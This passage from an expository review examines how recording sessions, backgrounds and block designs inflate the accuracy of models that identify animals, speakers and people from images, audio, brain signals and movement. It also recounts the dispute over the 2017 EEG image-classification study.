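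Stowell and colleagues also added a "background" class, so that the classifier could label a clip as containing no bird. This barely helped it tell individuals apart (p = 0.62).

### More recent work on animal sounds

*Detection, communication, and individual identification with deep audio embeddings*, a study of right whales, cites a review of 598 publications on identifying individual animals by sound. Of these, 96% indicated that individuals are distinguishable, and fewer than 5% used deep learning. The 96% figure is weaker evidence that animals have individual voices if many of the studies recorded each animal only once, as some of the earlier bird studies did.

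Some newer collections are better suited to holding out sessions. *OpenWhistle* (2026) contains 7,495 recording sessions of a small pod of bottlenose dolphins between November 2019 and March 2024, with about 6,272 hours of usable sound. The dolphins live together and share the same three underwater microphones, so a model can infer little about which dolphin is whistling from a session's background. *Neural Representations, Natural Connections* (2026) uses, among other data, calls from 45 zebra finches that biologists recorded in a soundproof booth over 147 sessions. The booth blocks outside noise, although the microphone's position can still differ between sessions.

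The same work also covers 16 little owls from the places and years that Stowell and colleagues studied. It tries a denoising model to make recording conditions more alike, but this may not be enough, since denoising did not hide the recording site in Jouaiti and Ma's full speech recordings.

In many wild populations, nobody knows which animal is calling, so there are no true labels to test against. In *Spatial validation of acoustic individual identification models without ground truths*, Best, Dassow and colleagues (2026) instead test models on cao-vit gibbons using the callers' locations. Synchronised recorders can locate each call, so a model must be wrong if it assigns simultaneous calls from two distant places to the same gibbon. But sound also carries traces of where it came from. If a model recognised the echo of a particular valley, its labels would form neat clusters on the map,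 and it would pass the check.

Labels can also introduce a shortcut. Eversteijn (2026), in *Effects of interpulse-interval variation on deep-learning classification of bat vocalizations*, reports that two labels in a bat data set represented the same species. The models still had to tell them apart, and may have used differences in recording source, location or conditions to do so.

### Keeping an encounter with an animal in one piece

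Photographs of animals are often taken in bursts, and ten pictures that a diver takes of a turtle within a minute can be as alike as neighbouring video frames. Recognising an individual animal from photographs of earlier encounters is called re-identification. Adam, Čermák and colleagues (2024) combined 37 re-identification collections in *WildlifeReID-10k*, with 140,488 images of 10,772 animals. They knew of only one available collection whose split took account of how the images had been gathered. The others had a random split or none.

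The exception is SeaTurtleID2022, which has 8,729 underwater photographs of 438 loggerhead turtles. Its standard split puts encounters from before 2020 in the training set and later ones in the test set. An encounter, usually one observation of an animal at one place and time, is a short session. Largely the same team had released SeaTurtleID2022 and argued then that random splits inflate scores because photographs from one encounter end up in both sets.

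For WildlifeReID-10k, the team kept encounters together in two ways. Where the images had dates, they put roughly the oldest 85% of each animal's observations in the training set and the rest in the test set. The cut-off date differs between animals, so one day's diving can supply training images of one turtle and test images of another, which puts that session on both sides of the split. This overlap should do little harm, because a model that matched images by that day's water would identify the wrong turtle.

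Most collections have no dates, so the team reconstructed encounters from the images:

1. Run every image through DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, which turns it into a list of numbers.
2. Compare all images of the same animal, and link two of them if the similarity of their lists exceeds a threshold.
3. Treat every chain of linked images as one encounter. If A links to B and B to C, all three belong together, even if A and C look different.
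4. Put all the chains in the training set, and divide the unlinked images at random between training and test sets.

The dated collections can be used to check the method. With a similarity threshold of 0.97, it found 5,601 surplus near-duplicates among 45,637 images and wrongly grouped 685 images from different dates. Choosing a threshold by eye for each collection raised the first number to 8,206 and lowered the second to 464. Of the clusters with two images, 97.5% came from a single date, compared with 77.4% of those with six or more.

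These figures show that images in a cluster usually belong together, but not how many images from the same encounter the method missed. If the turtle turns its head or the diver swims to its other side, the similarity between pictures taken before and after may fall below the threshold, and the pictures may end up on opposite sides of the split.

### What the random split was hiding

Adam and colleagues compared each split with a random one that had the same number of training and test images per animal. They used MiewID, a network built to re-identify individual animals across many species. The closed-set scores below are accuracies averaged over animals and then over collections. The open-set test includes animals without any reference picture, and its scores combine success at naming known animals with success at spotting new ones.

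| Collections and task | Random split | Encounters kept together | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with dates, closed-set | 81.5% | 69.2% | 12.3 points |
| 9 with dates, open-set | 72.6% | 55.9% | 16.7 points |
| 28 without dates, closed-set | 80.8% | 79.3% | 1.5 points |
| 28 without dates, open-set | 66.1% | 63.6% | 2.5 points |

The paper's results show that the inflation is 12.3 points in the closed-set test and larger in the open-set test, although its text gives 12.3 points as the open-set figure. SeaTurtleID2022 is one of the nine dated collections.

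The difference between 12.3 and 1.5 points has three possible explanations. The undated collections may have had less leakage. Splitting by date may also test for real change, such as ageing and new scars. Clustering may remove near-copies but leave other photographs from the same encounter on both sides of the split. Each row covers different animals, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, but the third possibility is enough to make 79.3% a doubtful estimate of performance on a new occasion.

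MiewID turns each picture into a list of numbers and gives a test picture the name of the most similar reference picture. The network was the same under both splits, and only the set of reference pictures changed. The 12.3-point difference therefore comes from easy matches with reference pictures from the same encounter, not from a shortcut that the network learned from one training set and not the other. Testing systems of this kind requires holding out sessions from the reference pictures as well as from the training data. MiewID's original training data also overlapped with the test collections, so even 69.2% may be too high for animals the network has never seen.

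*ApexID* (2026) later applied the same principle. It groups images by date, by session information in the file names or by similarity, and never divides a group between training and validation. But its groups can be very small. In one of its external tests, 5,324 images of seven gorillas form 4,215 groups, about 600 per gorilla. These seem unlikely to all be separate occasions, so images from the same day probably appear on both sides of the split.

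### How much of the score comes from outside the animal?

A split by date shows how much a score falls, but not which cue the model was using. For that, researchers cut the animal out of the picture, much as Stowell and colleagues cut the song out of the recording. Picek, Neumann and Matas (2024), in *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling*, did so for SeaTurtleID2022 with its split at 2020, and quoted earlier scores by the collection's creators:

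| Training and test images | Creators of SeaTurtleID2022 | Picek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 17.1% | 16.5% |
| Turtle only | 14.3% | 21.6% |
| Background only | 3.9% | 7.6% |

With 438 turtles, a uniform guess would be right about 0.2% of the time. Some turtles appear far more often than others, so favoring those would do better, but 3.9% and 7.6% still suggest that open water contains some information about which turtle is in it, even years later. Removing the background lowered the accuracy of the creators' network by 2.8 points but raised that of Picek and colleagues' network by 5.1. The networks' different training objectives may be part of the reason.

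On land, the background can help recognition much more. For lynx photographed by camera traps, also split at 2020, Picek and colleagues got 27.1% from the background alone and 49.7% from the whole picture. The background result is less surprising given that the cameras stay in place and the lynx keep their territories for years.

Picek and colleagues do not regard such information as cheating, because an ecologist who knows that a certain turtle visited the bay last week would reasonably expect to see it again. They therefore trained one model on the turtle alone and multiplied its output by a separate estimate based on how recently the system had recognised each turtle. This raised accuracy from 21.7% to 25.7%. Handling the two sources separately also lets the user switch one of them off.

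Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification*, applied the idea to 34 collections. They generated about 457,000 masks that mark the animal's outline, then tested the same models on whole images, on the animal alone, and on the image with the animal replaced by a flat colour. The score is the share of test pictures for which the most similar other picture shows the right individual. These are results for MegaDescriptor, another network for many species:

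| Collection | Random match | Whole image | Animal only | Animal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StripeSpotter (zebras) | 3.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 4.2% |
| SeaTurtleID2022 | 0.5% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 16.1% |
| CzechLynx | 1.9% | 61.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% |
| ATRW (tigers in zoos) | 1.2% | 95.9% | 92.4% | 84.4% |
| NDD20 (dolphins) | 1.6% | 85.2% | 35.6% | 61.4% |

To compare collections, Upadhyay and colleagues calculate how much of the above-chance score survives without the animal:

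shortcut signal = (score with animal removed − random score) / (whole-image score − random score)

The ratio is (84.4 − 1.2) / (95.9 − 1.2), or 88%, for the tigers, 17% for the turtles, and about 1% for the zebras. For animals identified by their coat or scales, a plain black silhouette is also tested, and the higher of the two scores is used.

The tiger results show why a high value does not prove that a model has failed. MegaDescriptor identifies 92.4% of the tigers with the background removed, so it can evidently recognise them without it. In the zoo footage, the background can also identify the tiger, and the whole-image score doesn't show which cue the model used. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore treat the value as a property of the benchmark.

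The dolphin results are more worrying, because the model scores 61.4% when the dolphin is cut out of the picture and only 35.6% when the dolphin is shown alone. Cutting out the animal leaves a hole in its shape, which could help the model, since biologists identify dolphins partly by the outline of the fin. But the animal-only picture contains the same outline, along with the markings, so much of the 61.4% must come from the surrounding scene, unless isolated animals on a plain background are too unfamiliar for the network.

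In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) compare background with animal in pictures where software has filled in the missing part, which avoids leaving a hole. They warn that a jaguar recognition system can score well by relying on the scenery or the silhouette instead of the coat pattern.

Such shortcuts can also change which model looks better. On the dolphins, MegaDescriptor beats MiewID by 39 points on whole images (85.2% against 45.8%), but by fewer than 6 points on the animal alone (35.6% against 29.9%). On humpback whale images, the two models are within a point of each other when the whole image is used, but with the whale removed, MiewID still identifies the right individual 72.1% of the time, against 28.4% for MegaDescriptor.

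The 92.4% for turtles is not directly comparable with the 17% in the earlier experiment, so it is not evidence that the problem was solved in two years. Upadhyay and colleagues used close-ups of heads. They excluded the test picture itself from the possible matches but otherwise followed each benchmark's rules, so where those rules permit it, the best match can be another picture from the same encounter. Training data also affect the comparison. Adam and colleagues had left MegaDescriptor out of their comparison because its training data overlapped so much with their test collections. A version not trained on the turtles scored 60.6% on whole images, 58.6% on the turtle alone and 13.9% with the turtle removed.

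That version also had no training on the lynx, yet it matched 45.7% of images with the lynx removed and 60.4% of whole images. A network can therefore use the backgrounds in a collection it has never trained on, because any system that compares whole scenes will rate two pictures from the same camera as similar.

Upadhyay and colleagues also tried to reduce shortcuts during training by showing MegaDescriptor only the animal in 25%, 50% or 75% of cases. Before this, 7 of the 34 collections fell into a "shortcut-driven" group, with weak recognition of the animal and a strong shortcut signal. The number stayed at 7 with the 25% setting, but fell to 4 at 50% and 3 at 75%. Some collections left the group only because the background had become less useful to the model, which still recognized the animal poorly. In a set of drone videos of cattle, both the animal and the background stayed highly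 predictive at every setting.

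## What has it shown for people identified by voice, face, brain signals or movement?

Some studies have recorded the same people repeatedly over months or years, so researchers can measure how much accuracy a model loses in later sessions. The cause of the loss is harder to establish, because the people and the recording conditions both change between sessions.

### Early tests of face and speaker recognition

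In the mid-1990s, the US Department of Defense's FERET programme tested face recognition algorithms on several sets of photographs and scored each set separately. One set was taken in the same sitting as the reference pictures, with a different facial expression. Another was taken on later days, and part of it at least a year later. The algorithms did much worse on the later photographs, but a picture taken a year later may differ in hairstyle and weight as well as in lighting.

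FERET also included photographs taken on the same day with a different camera and lighting. These isolate the effect of recording conditions better, since a face barely changes within a day.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run similar tests for speaker recognition since 1996, at first on telephone speech. In the early rounds, developers trained their systems on one call per speaker, on two calls from the same telephone, or on calls from two telephones. The institute also compared results on test calls from a number used in training with results on calls from a new number. A system that recognises the line has an advantage only on familiar numbers.

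### Treating the session as a separate term

Speaker recognition researchers also built the session into their models. The best-known example is joint factor analysis, which Patrick Kenny and colleagues developed in the mid-2000s. It describes each recording by a long list of numbers, M, and splits it into parts:

M = m + Vy + Ux + Dz

Here m is the average over all speakers. The columns of V are the main directions in which speakers differ, and y gives one speaker's position along them. The columns of U are the directions in which recordings of the same speaker differ, and x gives one session's position along them. Dz covers anything else specific to the speaker. Since y and z stay the same in all of a speaker's recordings and x changes from session to session, a system can estimate Ux and discount it. Probabilistic linear discriminant analysis (PLDA), which computer vision researchers first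 applied to faces, uses the same idea on shorter lists of numbers.

Estimating the session term requires speakers with more than one session, as a simplified version with a single number per recording shows:

recording = average + speaker term + session term

If B is the variance of the speaker term and W is the variance of the session term, a researcher with one recording per speaker can measure only the total, B + W. A total of 5 fits B = 4 and W = 1 as well as it fits B = 1 and W = 4. With two sessions per speaker, she can subtract one recording from the other, which cancels the speaker term. The differences have a variance of 2W, so she can calculate W and then subtract it from the total to get B.

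How the variance divides between speakers (B) and one speaker's sessions (W) affects whether a system attributes two new recordings to the same person. Suppose the recordings differ by 3, and the system judges by this difference alone. The difference has a variance of 2(B + W) = 10 for two different speakers and 2W for one speaker in two sessions. If W = 1, a difference of 3 is 2.7 times as likely for two speakers as for one. If W = 4, it is about equally likely for both, so it is no evidence either way.

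Cutting a single call into two clips does not help, because both clips have the same session term, which cancels along with the speaker term. W then appears to be close to zero, and the model treats the telephone line as part of the voice. The same mistake occurs if a speaker always calls from the same telephone.

A cold or a bad mood also makes one session differ from the next, so the session term contains real changes in the speaker as well as artefacts. This doesn't matter for verification, which only requires knowing what varies between a person's recordings. But a large W alone is not evidence of a large artefact.

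### Matching faces to voices in VoxCeleb

VoxCeleb is a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube, with over 100,000 clips from more than 20,000 videos. According to *Learnable PINs* (Nagrani, Albanie and Zisserman, 2018), the split supplied with it uses the same speakers for training and testing but different videos. This keeps neighbouring seconds of an interview on the same side of the split. However, one session can produce several videos. An actor promoting a film may give ten interviews in one hotel room in a day, and each can become a separate video.

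Nagrani and colleagues used the collection to train a network to decide whether a face and a voice belong together, without using the speakers' names. A matching pair was a face and three seconds of speech from the same face track, a continuous stretch of video showing one speaker. A non-matching pair came from two different tracks. This training rewards the network for using any trace that a video leaves in both picture and sound. For example, a cheap camera might both blur the face and muffle the voice.

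They looked for such shortcuts by varying where the matching pairs in the test came from. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the system wrongly rejects matching pairs as often as it wrongly accepts non-matching ones. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better.

| Source of the matching face and voice | AUC | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same face track | 74.6% | 33.6% |
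| Same video | 74.5% | 33.8% |
| Any of the person's videos | 73.8% | 34.1% |

Nagrani and colleagues take the small differences as some reassurance that the network relies mainly on identity. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because many of the pairs in the bottom row may also come from a single video. The test set has only five tracks per person (4,505 tracks of 901 people). If the split reserves only one test video per person, every pair comes from a single video, and the bottom row does not test new sessions.

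The test can also detect only traces that appear in both picture and sound. A network that compares two voice clips could use room echo, which a cropped picture of a face does not contain, so the result is little evidence about ordinary speaker recognition. The design also does not separate artefacts from real changes in the person, because a face and a voice from the same video share the speaker's age and state of health.

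### Brain recordings within and across sessions

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's weak magnetic fields with sensors around the head. In *Brainprints*, Wu, Ramdas and Wehbe (2022) asked whether MEG recordings identify people. They distinguished within-session variability, which is how much people differ from each other in the same session, from cross-session variability, which is how much one person's recordings differ between sessions. These roughly correspond to B and W in the speaker model. Identification works best when within-session variability is high and cross-session variability is low. If different people's recordings are similar within a session but everyone's change between sessions, Wu and colleagues suspect an artefact such as a drifting instrument.

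Wu and colleagues began with eight people who each read a chapter of *Harry Potter* in the scanner during a single visit. Under a random split, a classifier using the signal from a single instant identified the right reader 94% of the time, against a chance level of 12.5%. The readers had come on different days, so the researchers acknowledged that noise or equipment settings might be the main reason for the high accuracy.

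They then turned to two data sets with four people each, who looked at faces in four sessions or read sentences in three. They summarised each recording in three ways. The spatial feature captures which sensors rise and fall together, the temporal feature captures how the signal at one moment of a trial relates to the signal at other moments, and the frequency feature captures the strength of the signal at each frequency. The program gave each test recording the name of the person with the most similar reference recording. In the preprint version of the study, Wu, Ramdas and Wehbe (2020) reported these accuracies:

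| Feature | Same session (both tasks) | Other session, faces | Other session, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 100% | 82% | 72% |
| Temporal | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Frequency | 100% | 96% | 99% |

All the comparisons used 300 trials per recording, so the amount of data does not explain the losses. The session gap is 18 to 28 points for the spatial feature and at most 4 points for the others. With four people to choose from, chance accuracy is 25%, and the gaps could be quite different in a larger group.

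The spatial feature depends on the head's position among the sensors, which could change with every visit. Yet the sentence data had the larger gap even though they were corrected for head position. Wu and colleagues suggest that this correction may also remove information about head shape, which would make people harder to tell apart. Two of the four readers had two of their sessions on the same day, and accuracy between those two sessions was only 65.5%, below the 72% average.

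Another of their experiments shows that a model can lose much of its accuracy without a change of day. They compared recordings of 77 people at rest with recordings of the same people doing a memory task a few hours later. The frequency feature identified 98% of people when both recordings came from the same task, but only 19% to 26% when the tasks differed. The temporal feature fell from about 90% to about 15%. The change of task probably accounts for most of the loss. The spatial feature, which was the least reliable across days, did best here with 77%.

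The best evidence against a pure artefact comes from 15 people who viewed the same pictures in an MEG scanner and, on another day, while wearing EEG electrodes. Wu and colleagues matched recordings from one device to the other and identified 43% of people with either the temporal or the frequency feature, against a chance level of 6.7%. A trace of the MEG scanner is unlikely to help identify someone from an EEG recording. The matches may still depend partly on bodily traits other than brain activity, such as a person's typical eye movements.

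### Recording an empty room

da Silva Castanheira, Orozco Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Brief segments of neurophysiological activity enable individual differentiation*, used a control that comes close to a background-only test. They had MEG recordings of 158 people at rest, and recordings of the empty scanner room from the same days. They split each person's session in half and matched the halves in two ways, by the connections between brain regions and by the strength of each region's signal at different frequencies. This identified 94.9% and 96.2% of people.

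When the researchers replaced the brain recordings with empty-room recordings, accuracy was below 20%. Even this probably overstates how well room noise identifies people, because the researchers processed the empty-room data using each person's head position and anatomy, as they had done to estimate activity in each brain region. With only the raw sensor signals from the empty room, accuracy was below 5%. Chance is 0.6%, so the signals may still contain some information about the recording day, but room noise cannot explain most of the 95% accuracy.

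Empty-room recordings do not contain artefacts caused by a person in the scanner, such as those from muscle tension or head movement. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues therefore checked whether people with more head movement, eye movement or heartbeat interference were easier to identify, and found no relationship. This check could miss a small but distinctive artefact because it measures only the amount of interference, not its pattern.

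For 47 of the people, the archive also had a recording from another day, on average 202 days apart from the first. Matching by connections identified 89.4% of them, and matching by signal strength identified 97.9%. Choosing among 47 people is easier than choosing among 158, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, and the rise from 96.2% to 97.9% does not mean that people are easier to identify in a later session.

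Shorter recordings made the task much harder. With 30-second segments from different days, accuracy was 83.8% for connections and 61.6% for signal strength.

People with longer intervals between their visits were no harder to identify (r = 0.09 for connections and 0.08 for signal strength). But with 47 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.09 is about −0.20 to 0.37, so there could still be a moderate effect in either direction. Some of the stability may also come from each person's anatomy, which is part of the calculation on both days.

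### Brainwave authentication over several years

*Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe, 2025), a much larger study, found that time does matter. It analysed EEG recordings of 345 people who memorised words in 6,007 sessions, an average of 17 each. The task was verification, as in logging in to a computer. The researchers trained a network on 230 people, chose its settings using another 15, and tested it on the remaining 100. The system enrolled each test person using their first session, then had to recognise them from one second of signal in a later session.

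The equal error rate was 10.3% overall, but it depended on the interval between the two sessions:

| Time between sessions | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 6.7% |
| 7 days | 7.6% |
| Second month | 7.2% |
| 1 year | 14.3% |
| Fourth year | 24.6% |
| Fifth year | 47.5% |

Fallahi and colleagues point out that the last two figures rest on little data. Fewer than 15% of the test sessions took place more than a year after enrolment, and people who came back after so long may differ from the rest. The doubling within a year is better supported.

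The network turns each second of signal into a point, and points from the same session tended to cluster together. On average, two points from the same person were 0.75 apart and two from different people were 0.97 apart, so the session still had a considerable effect on the network's output. Fallahi and colleagues list noise, hair length, electrode position, ageing and mental state among the possible reasons, but their design cannot separate the effects of these.

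The timing rules out some explanations for the doubling. An assistant refits the cap at every visit, so a small shift of the electrodes should have the same effect after a day as after a year. The same applies to random differences in room noise. These artefacts may contribute to the 6.7%, but the later rise must come from something that accumulates or becomes more common with time, possibly ageing or a change of equipment.

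The laboratory used three types of headset, and the figures by interval combine all of them. If long intervals more often involved a change of headset, some of the apparent ageing is a device effect. Changing headsets can greatly increase errors. When people enrolled with one headset and returned with another, the equal error rate was about 12.5% for one pair of types, but 39% or 44% for another pair, depending on which came first. In the training set, 122 people had used the first pair in that order. Only 7 had used the second pair in one order and 2 in the other, so the network had few examples from which to learn what stays the same between those two headsets.

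A second enrolment session helped for a similar reason. It reduced the error in the next session from 6.9% to 4.9%, and a third made almost no further difference. Even so, the system is not ready for use. It rejected the rightful user about half the time when it compared the first session with all later ones, using four seconds of signal and a setting that admits one impostor in a thousand.

### Playing the same game for eight weeks

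Movement was less stable than brain signals in a study by Liebers, Burschik and colleagues (2023), *Exploring the Stability of Behavioral Biometrics in Virtual Reality*. For eight weeks, fifteen people played *Beat Saber*, a game in which the player slices flying blocks to the rhythm of a song, at home on the same model of headset. They always played the same song at the same difficulty, so the required movements did not change. Each session was one calendar day.

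Before training, Liebers and colleagues removed two obvious shortcuts: the player's height and where in the room the player stood. They replaced the absolute positions of the headset and hand controllers with the position of each hand relative to the head. The classifier therefore had no direct measure of either shortcut, although arm length still reveals something about height. They kept the rotation of the headset and controllers, and reduced each song to 72 numbers, such as the average and range of each measurement.

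On songs from the first session that the classifier had not seen, the F1 score was 86%. When Liebers and colleagues tested it on the second, third and fourth sessions, the score was 71%, 63% and 48%. Eight of the players completed at least eight sessions. For them the score was 83% within the first session and then developed as follows:

| Test session | Trained on session 1 only | Trained on all earlier sessions |
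|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 65% | 96% |
| 4 | 55% | 78% |
| 5 | 42% | 74% |
| 6 | 48% | 83% |
| 7 | 34% | 100% |
| 8 | 27% | 71% |

The score fell from 83% to 27%, but with eight people the exact figures mean little. The 27% has a standard error of about 14 points, and the bump in session 6 came from a single player.

Retraining helped in every session where it was possible. It gave the classifier more recent examples, but also more examples overall, from a wider range of days. Recency alone does not explain the benefit. The classifier trained on session 1 scored 71% on session 2, while the one trained on sessions 1 and 2 scored 96% on session 3, even though each was tested on the session right after its last training session. With a second day of data, the classifier may have learned which movements vary from day to day, much as a second call lets a speaker model estimate W.

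The classifiers' most influential features also support this. Three of the top five in the first classifier measured head rotation, but none of these three was in the top five of any classifier trained on several sessions. Head rotation may have reflected how the headset sat on the first day, which would be a session artefact, or how beginners move their heads. One player's head movements became visibly smaller over the weeks, which is a real change in behaviour.

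Liebers and colleagues tested whether practice was responsible by correlating each player's improvement in the game with the change in how well the classifier recognised that player. The correlation was close to zero (r = −0.07). This does not rule out practice, because with 15 players the 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.46, and a player's movements can change without the game score rising.

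The later scores may also be too high, because each player presumably used the same headset throughout, mostly in the same home. If a headset had its own slight tracking error, that error would have helped the classifier identify the player in every session.

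## What if each class was recorded in only one session?

Researchers could hold out sessions of brain signals and *Beat Saber* songs because the volunteers came back to be recorded again. Many data sets have only one session per class. The ornithologist's first recordings were like this, with one bird recorded beside the river and the other in the dry wood. Holding out either session would remove one of the birds from training.

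As with a single recording per speaker, more clips from the same two sessions would not help her separate the difference between the birds from the difference between the places. She would have to record the first bird in the wood or the second beside the river.

She could train on the first half of each session and test on the second half. This keeps near-identical neighbouring clips apart, but the river is audible in both halves, so the model could still rely on it. Switching to verification wouldn't help either, because the model could tell from the backgrounds alone which pairs came from the same bird.

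That leaves indirect evidence. EEG researchers have produced several kinds of it in a dispute that began in 2018, and the two sides still disagree.

### Forty classes of picture in forty blocks

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues published *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*. Six people looked at 2,000 photographs while 128 electrodes recorded their EEG. The photographs came from 40 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with 50 photographs per class. Each person saw all 50 photographs of a class in one block, for half a second each, followed by a blank screen for 10 seconds before the next class. A neural network identified the class from less than half a second of EEG with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The best earlier work the paper cited had reached 29% with 12 classes.

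Each block works like a very short session. A person's posture, alertness and electrode contact hardly change in 25 seconds but do change over many minutes, and the EEG signal drifts with them. The split assigned 80% of the photographs to training, 10% to model selection and 10% to testing. Every test photograph therefore came from the same 25 seconds as about 40 training photographs of its class.

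A program could have solved this benchmark without any brain signal, using only the person and the time of each trial. It could copy the label of that person's training picture closest in time. This would almost never be wrong, because a training picture of the same class was usually within a second or so, while the nearest picture of another class was more than 10 seconds away. The network was not given the time, but its input signal changes over time, and the dispute is about how much of its 82.9% accuracy came from those changes.

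### Recognising the block without the class

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, reran the released code on the released data and got 93.7% accuracy. When they cut each trial down to a single one-millisecond sample, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen, the network still reached 92.9%. A response to a picture unfolds over several hundred milliseconds, so one random instant should contain little information about it. But a voltage that stays roughly constant for a whole block can be read equally well at any instant.

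Next, they trained on five of the six people and tested on the sixth, so that no test block had contributed to training. Accuracy was between 1.8% and 4.2% for every combination of classifier, window length and number of electrodes. Many of these scores are slightly above the chance level of 2.5%, but this is weak evidence that the classifiers did better than chance. There were only 240 blocks, and if a classifier tends to get a whole block right or wrong, the standard error is about 1 percentage point.

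In this version of the study, Li and colleagues also made new recordings with a single volunteer. In one recording they repeated the block design with the same pictures in the same order, and in another they shuffled the pictures so that each block contained a mixture of classes. No classifier did better than chance on the shuffled pictures, and the result was the same with film clips of 12 kinds of activity.

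The shuffled recording also allowed a session-label test. Li and colleagues discarded the true classes and labelled every trial with the number of its block. Since each block now contained a random mixture of pictures, a classifier could name the right block only from something that the trials of that block had in common, apart from what was in the pictures. They ran the test on the unfiltered signal and again after a filter had removed everything outside 14–71 Hz, including the slow drift:

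| Classifier | True classes, unfiltered | Block labels, unfiltered | Block labels, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 2.7% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.4% | 99.8% | 2.3% |
| Convolutional network | 2.1% | 95.4% | 47.7% |
| Recurrent network, as in the 2017 study | 0.7% | 76.7% | 9.2% |
| Small fully connected network | 1.5% | 37.8% | 3.1% |

With 40 blocks, chance accuracy is 2.5% in every column. Even classifiers as simple as nearest neighbours identify the block almost perfectly from the unfiltered signal. Most of the classifiers fail on the filtered signal, but the convolutional network still identifies the right block almost half the time, so removing slow drift does not remove every trace of the block.

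A session-label test can show that session artefacts are enough to produce a high score, but not that a particular model used them, and the data for this test came from one person in a different laboratory. The most direct evidence about the original data comes from Li and colleagues, who removed the slow part of the signal and reran the original code. Accuracy fell from about 93% to 32.4% when they removed everything below 14 Hz, and to about 30% with cut-offs of 10 Hz and 5 Hz. Some genuine brain responses are also slow, so drift may not account for the whole 60-point loss. However, 30% is still 12 times the chance level.

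The 2017 study also trained an image-recognition program to reproduce the codes that the network derived from the EEG, and presented the result as computer vision guided by the brain. Li and colleagues replaced the EEG codes with random ones, using one code per class and adding some noise for each picture. The image program learned to reproduce these too. On 30 classes from another picture collection, a classifier that used the random codes was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.9% for one that used the image program's ordinary output. Success at this stage is therefore not evidence that the EEG contained information about the pictures. The codes only had to be similar within a class and different between classes, and a network that recognises blocks produces such codes.

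### The reply from the original group

*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020) is a response from the group that ran the 2017 study, who accept part of the criticism. The 2017 paper described a filter, but the group had used unfiltered signals, and they agree that slow drift raised the accuracy. They deny that drift explains the whole result.

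After filtering, Palazzo and colleagues' newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, classified the original recordings with 48.8% accuracy using only activity between 55 and 95 Hz. The 2017 network reached 21.8% in the same band. Palazzo and colleagues argue that such fast activity is unlikely to reveal which block a recording came from, because any similarity between neighbouring moments disappears within a fraction of a second.

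They also ran a control that resembles a background-only test. The EEG had kept running during the 10-second blank screens between blocks. If the signal drifted slowly, a blank period should look like the block before or after it. They gave these periods to models trained on the picture trials and counted a prediction as correct if it was either of the two neighbouring classes, so chance was 2 in 40, or 5%. The four models scored between 3.8% and 9.1%.

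For their own session-label test, Palazzo and colleagues recorded six people looking at pictures in shuffled order. With block labels, their models scored between 5.1% and 11.4%. They describe this as at most 9 points above chance, but they use the chance level for 40 classes. Each person saw 1,000 pictures in blocks of 50, which makes 20 blocks and a chance level of 5%. The models were therefore at most 6.4 points above chance, which supports the researchers' case better than the figure they give.

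Palazzo and colleagues blame the much higher scores of Li and colleagues on how those recordings were made. The volunteers sat through more than 23 minutes of pictures with nothing to do and no reported break, and no eye tracker checked whether they were looking. Palazzo and colleagues cite guidelines that recommend a rest after 5 to 7 minutes. A volunteer who has stopped paying attention responds little to the pictures, so the signal is mostly drift. Palazzo and colleagues report that their own sessions lasted about 4 minutes, but that figure counts only the time with pictures on the screen, while the 23 minutes include the blank screens. Counted the same way, their sessions lasted nearly 6 minutes, about a quarter as long.

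### How well do the two sides' tests hold up?

Li and colleagues' test on held-out people changes two things at once, because a new person brings both new blocks and a different brain and skull. Fallahi and colleagues found that EEG differs enough between people to identify them. A classifier that had learned genuine responses to dogs and pianos from five people might therefore still fail on a sixth, so the chance-level result is compatible with both sides' accounts. It does contradict the 2017 paper's more ambitious claim that the network had found a general code for visual categories.

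The 48.8% result also has a weakness, because Palazzo and colleagues kept the 2017 split, in which every test trial shared its block with many training trials. Their argument about fast activity applies to the waves themselves but not to their strength. Tense jaw or forehead muscles produce fast electrical activity, and a person can keep the same muscles tense for a whole block. A filter that passes 55–95 Hz lets this activity through. The convolutional network's result in the session-label test also shows that information about the block can survive filtering, although that test used a different filter and recordings that Palazzo and colleagues object to.

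The blank-screen test provides evidence against a drift that continues smoothly from one block to the next, but weaker evidence against other traces of the block. When the pictures stop, the viewer may relax, blink or look away, giving the models a kind of signal that was absent from their training data. They might then fail to recognise a block even if they had relied on its traces before. Running the unfiltered 2017 network on the blank screens would help check this. Both sides agree that this network benefited from drift, so a near-chance score would mean that the test can't detect drift. The blank-screen results in the reply are all for filtered signals.

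The reply's case is strongest in the comparison between true blocks and arbitrary ones. If a model recognises nothing except the block, it should do equally well whether a block contains one class or a mixture. Li and colleagues later extended their recordings to six people for the published version of their critique, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*. Palazzo and colleagues set those results beside their own, with nearly the same filter:

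| Recordings and model | One class per block | Shuffled pictures, block labels |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, convolutional network, each person separately | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, their version of the same network, each person separately | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Palazzo and colleagues, EEG-ChannelNet, all persons together | 40.5% | 15.8% |

In the top row, showing a single class per block does not improve accuracy. The two columns agree less closely for individual volunteers. One scored 48.1% and 19.2%, and another scored 70.5% and 84.1%. In the bottom row, the columns differ by almost 25 points, even though chance is lower on the left (2.5% against 5%).

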